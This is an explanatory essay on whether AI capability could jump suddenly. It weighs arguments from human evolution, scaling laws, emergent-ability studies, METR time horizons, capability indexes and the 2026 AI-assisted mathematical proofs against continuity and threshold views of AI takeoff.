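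He compares people who cite evolution to someone who worries that new cars will explode because one manufacturer's did. It turns out that "insane space clowns" ran that company and used landmines as hubcaps. Its accidents are no evidence about other manufacturers' cars, because those manufacturers don't use landmines. He argues that once people know why humans took off, and that the cause is absent from AI training, they should stop citing human evolution in forecasts of AI.

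Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible. AI systems might speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply once they contribute more than people do, or they might look for new training data themselves. But he expects both to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would suddenly introduce a process many thousands of times faster than the one before. He also thinks both would be easier to study in advance, since researchers can already run experiments on weaker versions.

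The claim about waste applies better to training than to use. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, open a new chat and find no trace of the explanation. This looks a lot like the loss Pope attributes to death. Developers already use notes, memory features and training on past work to recover some of what is lost, so the benefit may come gradually. The size of the benefit is unclear, because much of what a model works out in a conversation is probably trivial or already known.

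### Disputes over Pope's history and his logic

Kulveit mainly objected that Pope's version of evolutionary history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass on information without genes. They teach and imitate, mothers affect their young through hormones, and beavers leave behind dams. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two brain regions respond both when the animal acts and when it watches another do the same, which Kulveit took as a sign of substantial machinery for imitation. If preserving a lifetime's learning was so valuable, and animals already had the means to do it, it is odd that no species had taken advantage of it.

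He offered another story, in which culture itself evolves. Ideas and practices spread from brain to brain, and at some point each one began to produce more than one copy on average. That started a second evolutionary search, much faster than the genetic one, which led to the discovery of fire, language and trade. To show how this differs from Pope's story, he imagined a world where reciting a particular string of 128 bits casts a helpful spell. Our ancestors could have had more than enough capacity to pass on 128 bits for millions of years and still lacked the right ones. Progress would then be very sudden, and measuring how much information they passed on would not have predicted it.

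One commenter replied that none of the older channels could carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Kulveit accepted this for the sake of argument and said it supported him, because language would be a new kind of code and such inventions can easily arrive abruptly. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises Kulveit as concluding that researchers don't agree on which innovation was decisive. Pope's argument depends on knowing the mechanism well enough to say that AI lacks it. Kulveit was also sceptical of people who confidently predict a jump from the same history, and his objection doesn't support their predictions.

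The archaeology mostly favours Kulveit. Key and colleagues' unbroken record of toolmaking suggests that transmission began long before takeoff, although it can't show how much information each generation passed on. Pope could reasonably reply that early transmission carried too little information for complicated skills, and that its capacity grew later. That growth would need its own explanation, and it might also have had a threshold.

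Experiments support part of Byrnes's objection that Pope leaves out the selection and accumulation of ideas. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers make paper aeroplanes, baskets or stone tools, each learning from the person before. The products improve more reliably when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger. Volunteers don't need to understand why a design works, as long as they copy the successful ones. So selection seems necessary, but at least in simple tasks it can be quite mechanical. An AI is therefore less likely to need a deep new form of judgement before it can accumulate anything, and it is more likely that developers could build the process gradually by scoring results.

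Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, disputed Pope's logic rather than his history. He argued that even if Pope has the right mechanism, knowing why something happened in one case doesn't make it irrelevant to another. He also thought Pope's two routes to fast takeoff closely resembled what humans did. He compared AI that helps train AI to people working out how to teach other people, and AI that seeks out its own training data to adults preparing lessons for children.

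Pope replied that the human jump supports a general tendency towards sudden jumps only if such a tendency made the human jump more likely. He believes the loss of each generation's learning made that jump almost certain with or without the tendency, so it doesn't change the odds that the tendency exists. Mowshowitz argued that if civilisation had instead developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, a sudden jump in AI would have seemed less likely, so what actually happened must make one seem more likely, at least slightly. Pope answered that such a world was close to impossible, and that seeing it would have contradicted nearly all his models of how learning systems improve.

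Mowshowitz is right about the direction of the evidence, but its strength depends on how sure one is of Pope's mechanism. Someone who is certain of it should not update. Someone who thinks a human jump was certain if there is a general tendency toward such jumps, but had only an even chance otherwise, should double their odds that the tendency exists. Near certainty about Pope's mechanism is hard to justify, given how little anyone knows about why cumulative culture began. But even doubling the odds is a modest change, which would raise a probability of 10 percent to about 18 percent.

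### What one case can support

The human example is also a sample of one. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other cases where greater intelligence brings dominance and finds that the pattern doesn't hold. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. In general, the cleverest animal in an area does not control the others. This suggests that human dominance comes from a difference in kind rather than an advantage that grows steadily with intelligence. That fits the threshold view, but it also means there is no second case to show how common such differences are, or whether another lies above the human level.

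Humans are also not a random sample, because only a species that developed general intelligence can wonder how it happened. One commenter on Ngo's post suggested that humans may owe culture to an extraordinarily lucky combination of mutations. Even if only one promising lineage in a million had such luck, the resulting people would still find a sudden jump in their history. They could infer that a jump is possible, but not how often to expect one from a process like evolution or AI training.

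Human evolution is strong evidence that wide competence can arise without separate training in every field, because selection for survival and reproduction produced minds able to do physics, using a brain not very different from an ape's. It is a much weaker guide to timing, partly because there is no agreed way to match its parts to the parts of AI development. Although Byrnes criticizes Pope, he agrees with him that evolution is a poor model for training an AI. He would compare training to what a person learns in a lifetime, and evolution to the researchers' search for better learning methods. On that mapping, the ape-to-human jump is evidence that a small change in a learning method can matter enormously, but it is almost no evidence about whether ability will leap in the middle of a training run.

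## What scaling curves and emergent abilities show

AI development has left much better records than human evolution, which can't show when a jump in AI would happen. Since about 2020 researchers have plotted how language models improve as developers spend more on training them, and both sides of the takeoff debate cite the resulting curves.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that go into training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of computation:

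L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here L is the loss on text the model has not seen, C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as computation increases. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much. Later versions of the law add a fixed term, because no model could predict everything people write.

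Some of the trends in the 2020 paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and developers now use scaling laws to forecast a model's loss before they train it. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the Marin team publicly registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before a large training run in 2026, and that the run's loss was lower than predicted.

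Nobody can forecast abilities as well as loss. In remarks transcribed on the web page *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI staff member calls the loss predictable but describes the greater intelligence that comes with a lower loss as "intangible" and "mysterious". Abilities are harder to forecast partly because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a model goes from giving the right token a probability of 10 percent to giving it 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0002, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

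A smooth loss curve is equally compatible with thousands of small, sudden gains at different times and with slow improvement in every skill. It is harder to reconcile with one sudden gain that improves the prediction of most kinds of text at once. If a common core of reasoning formed abruptly during training, and the model used it to predict text, the loss would probably drop visibly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

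Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples from published tests. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they had about 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion weights scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 still scored no better than chance at 175 billion weights, and only Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, clearly did better.

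Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of this abruptness came from the scoring. The arithmetic tests gave credit only if every digit was right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily, its chance of getting every digit right rises steeply, for the same reason that small gains in reliability per step make much longer tasks possible.

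"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. GPT-3 models of different sizes multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens someone would have to change to correct them, the jump disappeared and the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models got some sums exactly right. The paper also examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that had supplied many of the examples of emergence. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first.

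Image-recognition networks improve gradually with size, but Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately made one kind appear to gain an ability suddenly. They gave credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual progress, and showed that on several tasks small models' loss improved while their scores stayed at chance. But they noted that this doesn't explain at what size the score will start to rise. The two papers therefore disagree less about the data than about whether the score should track gradual progress or usable answers, since a partly correct sum shows progress but is no use to an accountant.

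Some jumps in performance still appear under a better metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, models of all three sizes stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The pattern remained when the researchers used scores that give partial credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

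In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found another source of real jumps. They trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting weights. On some tasks the copies split into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden breakthrough, even in the loss on that task, at a size that depended partly on luck. The models were much smaller than those companies sell, but companies do train very few models at the largest size. If their models behave the same way, users could see a sudden gain even though the odds of success had risen gradually.

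Neither kind of jump is by itself a generality threshold. Even if every example from 2022 were real, the abilities appeared at very different model sizes, from 13 billion weights for some arithmetic to 540 billion for word meanings. That looks like a long series of small thresholds. A system would become general suddenly only if many of these thresholds were close together, or if the lack of one skill held back most of the others.

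### Christiano and Yudkowsky on trends

Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about the same problem before Wei and colleagues published. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports an exchange that began when the researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of text prediction. The blogger Gwern Branwen replied that it isn't obvious from the scores that a model at 0.80 will be useful while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. OpenAI's staff might have had faith in scaling in 2015, but they couldn't have said how large models would have to be to become interesting.

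Yudkowsky thought the gradualists were misleadingly substituting one quantity for another. They pointed to a smooth trend in one measure and then expected what AI can do in the world to change smoothly too. He expected smooth trends to continue even as the world ended. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could use those trends to predict when each important jump would happen, but nobody has made such observations.

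Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to use gradual trends to forecast how many jobs AI does, how much people pay for it and how it scores on any existing benchmark. He said Yudkowsky could propose another measure if he thought none of these captured the impacts that matter. Christiano's central forecast was that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

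Alexander sided mostly with Christiano, arguing that after a long period of gradual progress, we need some positive reason to expect a sudden jump soon. But he also noticed that the argument was hard to settle because Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so both views predict the same observations until then.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one thing to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16 percent. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. That result roughly doubles the odds in favour of whatever assumptions led Yudkowsky to his higher estimate. But someone who expected smooth, fast progress could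 have given the same estimate, so the result is little evidence about whether a threshold exists.

Christiano was right to ask for measures closer to real consequences than loss, and that a theory should make predictions about some of them. Yudkowsky was right that people can't use a trend to predict when an event will happen unless they know how the two are related. They can learn that relation from past cases when the event is ordinary, such as AI becoming useful to programmers, but not when the event is an AI becoming able to overpower its developers, because there are no past cases.

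### OpenAI's loss record

Much better data came four years later, when Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI calls the measure log-perplexity, but it is the usual next-token loss averaged over the text, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The test text is OpenAI's own code, which outsiders have never had, so it is unlikely to have slipped into the training data.

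The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each into a typical probability, e^(−L).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
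| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

Between GPT-4 and the model that did groundbreaking mathematics, the typical probability rose by only about seven percentage points. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on this scale. Branwen made the same point earlier, with weaker evidence. The last row is an attempt at such a prediction, but "transformative" is too vague to check strictly.

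Progress has also accelerated sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The scaling law alone does not predict this acceleration, because each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by slightly less than the one before. OpenAI must have increased computation much faster than before, found better methods, or done both.

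A commenter on *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power it already had. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks any explanation that is more exciting has to be more convincing than this one.

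The early part of the record fits that explanation. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then, according to Mowshowitz, barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4. That is about twice the old fitted rate, well below seven times. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI concedes that it had little test text, and the models did not all divide text into tokens the same way. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

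If gw is right, the fall should soon slow down as OpenAI runs out of delayed improvements, but it may not if AI is doing much of the research. That disagreement is about self-improvement. The threshold theory doesn't predict either outcome, because it concerns how much a model can do at a given loss, not how quickly developers get there. The break doesn't refute continuity either, since people who hold that view expect abilities to have precursors and can accept that progress sometimes speeds up.

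The period from 2023 to late 2025 is more informative, because OpenAI's models became far more capable with almost no change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a trained model for solving problems. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all.

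Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how quickly models with downloadable weights improve without a change in pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores among all the reasoning models it covers, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. So if the leading companies agreed to cap pretraining loss, as Pachocki has proposed, they might only halve the speed of progress, though the figure might not carry over to their closed models. A model could also cross a threshold of generality during reinforcement learning while its pretraining loss stayed the same, which is a further reason to doubt such a cap.

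### Time horizons

METR's time horizons come closer to what Christiano asked for, because they measure AI in units of human work. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It paid them extra for speed or success, gave them up to eight hours and took the geometric mean of the successful times, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. It then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

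| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |

The last figure comes from episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with David Rein of METR. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew 1,500-fold in six years, doubling every seven months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it grew almost sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) gives the same two rates. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told the Star that her team had not expected "such a straight line".

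Unlike loss, such a trend can be used to forecast when AI will be able to do tasks of a given length. A working month is about 167 hours, or five doublings from Opus 4.5's horizon. AI should reach that length around May 2027 at the faster rate and in late 2028 at the slower one. The forecast applies only to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and a checkable result. METR may also have trouble checking the forecast, given the measurement problems that Kinniment and colleagues reported.

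In the online supplement to their book, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that METR's curve is fairly smooth and predictable, but they don't find this reassuring. They give the example of bacteria that double every hour in a dish, which take a day or two to become visible and only a few more hours to cover the dish. They add that progress looks jumpy on other measures. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol shocked people, although researchers could later draw a graph showing that Go programs had been steadily improving.

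Christiano's view made a smooth curve in time horizons likely, while Yudkowsky's allowed either a smooth curve or a jump, so the two camps did not make opposite predictions. The smooth curve that was observed favors Christiano's view, but only slightly, because Yudkowsky would also have given a smooth curve a good chance in any period before the threshold.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index would be a better place to see a jump in many abilities at once. It combined 37 benchmarks when Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, described it. Indexes of this kind assume that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

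P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model two points below the question's difficulty gets it right 12 percent of the time, and a model two points above it gets it right 88 percent of the time. A single question can therefore go from nearly impossible to easy while θ rises steadily. If θ itself jumps, all-or-nothing scoring on one test is a much less likely explanation. The spacing of the scale does depend on the formula, however, so a point at the top need not represent the same gain as a point at the bottom.

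Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. That was ahead of the trend, but five points is only about four months of progress at that rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found one larger break, between ordinary models and reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. It tested how well eight kinds of curve, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date, predicted later models when fitted to early data. The tests covered the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for each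 type of model. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also fitted well on individual measures, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

This jump is real, and it appears on a measure that does not depend on one scoring rule. It came with a change of method, as Yudkowsky would expect. He argued in his debate with Christiano that the Wright brothers did not succeed by building a plane with four times the wingspan of a failed one. But the jump was modest, and progress was steady again afterwards. The jump was also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and where companies had focused their training. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it. A generality threshold should bring gains in fields that nobody trained for, but Epoch has the least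 evidence about those fields.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no acceleration at that time, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic's recent acceleration is less likely to be the start of a self-improvement loop, and the industry's record looks like one useful invention spreading from company to company.

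### ARC-AGI-3

The most abrupt recent change was on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and how to win by experiment. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. At launch, humans could solve every game, and the best AI models scored under 1 percent.

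By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. It had also scored 100 percent on another setup, which ARC Prize verified but which used software adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Of these measures, this one comes closest to what a believer in a threshold would predict, which is almost no competence on unfamiliar problems and then rapid mastery. A believer in continuity could also have predicted a fast rise, since scores often rise quickly once companies start working on a benchmark. The scoring also hides early progress, because a system that wins a game very slowly gets little credit.

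The speed of the improvement alone doesn't show whether it was steady or sudden. If the score is treated as a success rate, going from 1 to 70.3 percent raised the odds of success from 1 in 99 to about 2.4 to 1. That is a roughly 230-fold increase, or about eight doublings in eight months. The odds could have doubled every month or risen in a single leap in the summer. The scores of models released in between could help distinguish the two, especially if someone rescored their attempts by how many games they finished at any speed.

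The same model's score rose from 70.3 to 100 percent when the software around it changed, so it already had ability that the standard setup did not bring out. This is a capability overhang, but engineers removed it within days or weeks of the model's release, on a test they were trying to pass.

### How the forecasters did

If thresholds were common, people who extrapolate trends should often be surprised. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everybody had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, did worst. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

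Todd's own forecast was also wrong. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people expected, but models reached 94 percent by September.

An underestimate can come from expecting a smooth curve with too shallow a slope, so this result does not necessarily support Yudkowsky. On a test with a maximum score, a modest error about the underlying pace produces a large error in the middle of the range. In the formula above, with a = 1, a model that is three and a half points more able than expected scores 94 percent instead of 32.

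Revenue has no such ceiling, and forecasters underestimated it too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Customers buy AI for thousands of uses, so revenue can rise without any one ability appearing suddenly. The simplest explanation for both errors is that the forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Christiano and Yudkowsky could each have made or avoided that mistake without changing their views on thresholds.

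## Whether language models have already crossed the threshold

Some researchers think the leading language models are already general, and others think they never will be. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Breadth is the share of tasks a system can do, however it learned them. Transfer is success in domains absent from its training. Discovery is the ability to work out new things unaided and then build on them.

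A system trained separately on ten thousand jobs would have great breadth but perhaps no transfer. A bright child can do far fewer things, but can learn a game that nobody around them has played. Soares's argument depends mostly on transfer and discovery, because humans reached the Moon without being trained to do it or having anyone to learn it from. Both are much harder to measure than breadth. Language models have trained on text about nearly every subject, so it is hard to find a domain absent from their training on which to test transfer. Testing discovery takes time and someone able to judge the results.

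### The case that general AI is here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a similar claim in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first and lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold medals at olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and noted that very few people reach the third.

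Chen and colleagues rest much of their case on fairness. They think machines should be judged on the same evidence as people, who credit each other with general intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining anyone's brain.

Several philosophers objected in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin argued that a big enough lookup table could answer any typed question, but nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in a person because we already know a human brain is producing it. The lookup table example explains why breadth is weak evidence that a system has crossed a threshold. The table contains only answers that somebody already had, so it could cover an enormous range of questions without any transfer or discovery.

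Will Conner complained that Chen and colleagues had dismissed agency too quickly. They concede that language models don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. An oracle may well count as intelligent, but the AI in Soares's argument plans and acts, so a system could satisfy the Nature definition and still lack the agency his argument requires.

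*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply on the blog of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is blunter. It accuses Chen and colleagues of confusing success at individual tasks with intelligence, and of redefining AGI so that current models qualify. The second complaint is partly a dispute over what "AGI" should mean. For the threshold argument, the most interesting claim Chen and colleagues make is that no clear line separates general intelligence from its absence, and that any exact cutoff would be arbitrary. If so, AGI can already be here without having arrived at a particular moment.

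### Scoring models against people

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the psychologists who test it in people. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of test results.

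| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The largest gain is in reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which is where someone who believes in a common core would look first. But if one core had improved everything, the other abilities should have improved by more similar amounts, and three did not change at all. Some of the gains in vision and hearing probably came from developers giving the models new kinds of input. The table covers only two models, two years apart, so it can't show whether any gains were sudden.

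The total also depends on how one combines the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions is hardly generally intelligent, yet equal weighting deducts at most ten points for this. Multiplying the scores, as one might for a job that requires all ten abilities, would give GPT-5 zero.

GPT-5 is now several generations old, and newer models would score higher. Many systems also keep notes and search them, which Reynolds regards as faking memory. For discovery, a system's ability to identify which notes are worth keeping matters more than whether its memory is genuine.

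### Byrnes on the missing core

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes defines AGI by the ability to figure out how to do something one doesn't yet know how to do, and thinks it is wrong to define it by counting skills. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that language models will never fully have this ability, however much developers scale them up or train them further. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which he expects a different kind of AI to have.

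His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so the design can't be too complicated. Yet this design produced farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with industrial design. An economist might expect people to do a lot of work adapting AI to the job, while researchers who believe in language models expect AI to do that work. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to, because an AI with the core would learn industrial design for itself, as a person does. His practical test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. In 2025 he thought existing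 systems were nowhere near this and still needed humans to keep stepping in and assigning the next task.

Byrnes guesses that such an AI could learn from scratch on roughly one consumer gaming chip, with less than a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. He bases this guess on opinions about what the brain computes, and does not defend it in the post. One objection is that someone would already have found an AI that was so powerful and needed so little computing power. He answered that the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for years despite a million-dollar prize. Such an AI may also be hard to find, even if it turns out to be simple.

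Pope explains how a language model can be broad without having a core of general ability. In his view, it is broad because it has trained on what people have written about nearly everything. It can improve further by itself in a field only if it is better at judging its outputs than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, score them and train on the best. Each field has its own data and its own gap between judging and producing, so there is no single level of ability at which progress becomes possible in all fields.

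Byrnes accepts part of this, but he thinks judgment can improve even when nobody supplies the right answers. If he is right, a system with good enough judgment could enter a field with no training data and make steady progress. Pope would expect it to stay mediocre until somebody found or made the data.

### The proofs of 2026

In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that AI hadn't autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. This is no longer true. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

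A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and ran to 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

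The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the code compiled and proved that statement. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have themselves been proved unable to accept a false result. Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still takes thirteen statements from the argument without proving them.

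In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) denies that the proof shows AGI has arrived. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have found the proof without him. Alpöge gives Claude more credit. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he brought two ideas together in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

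The Riemann proof is a poor example of unaided discovery, but other results from that autumn are better ones. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results and the Exponential Time refutation make it hard to maintain that people always supply the important ideas.

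### How much judgment a proof checker replaces

Byrnes's claim was about judgment in fields where software cannot check the answers, so a sceptic could say that the proofs of 2026 are not evidence against it.

That is too quick, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof. Suppose a proof requires 100 choices between two plausible directions. If Lean could check only the finished proof, a blind search might need 2^100 attempts, or about 10^30. If it could confirm useful progress after every five choices, 20 × 2^5 = 640 attempts would be enough. Real proofs fall in between, because a lemma can be true but useless. Something therefore has to judge which directions are promising before the proof is complete.

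Claude supplied some of that judgment in the Riemann proof. The argument uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians. At least in mathematics, Claude seems to have had the sense of plausibility that Byrnes calls discernment.

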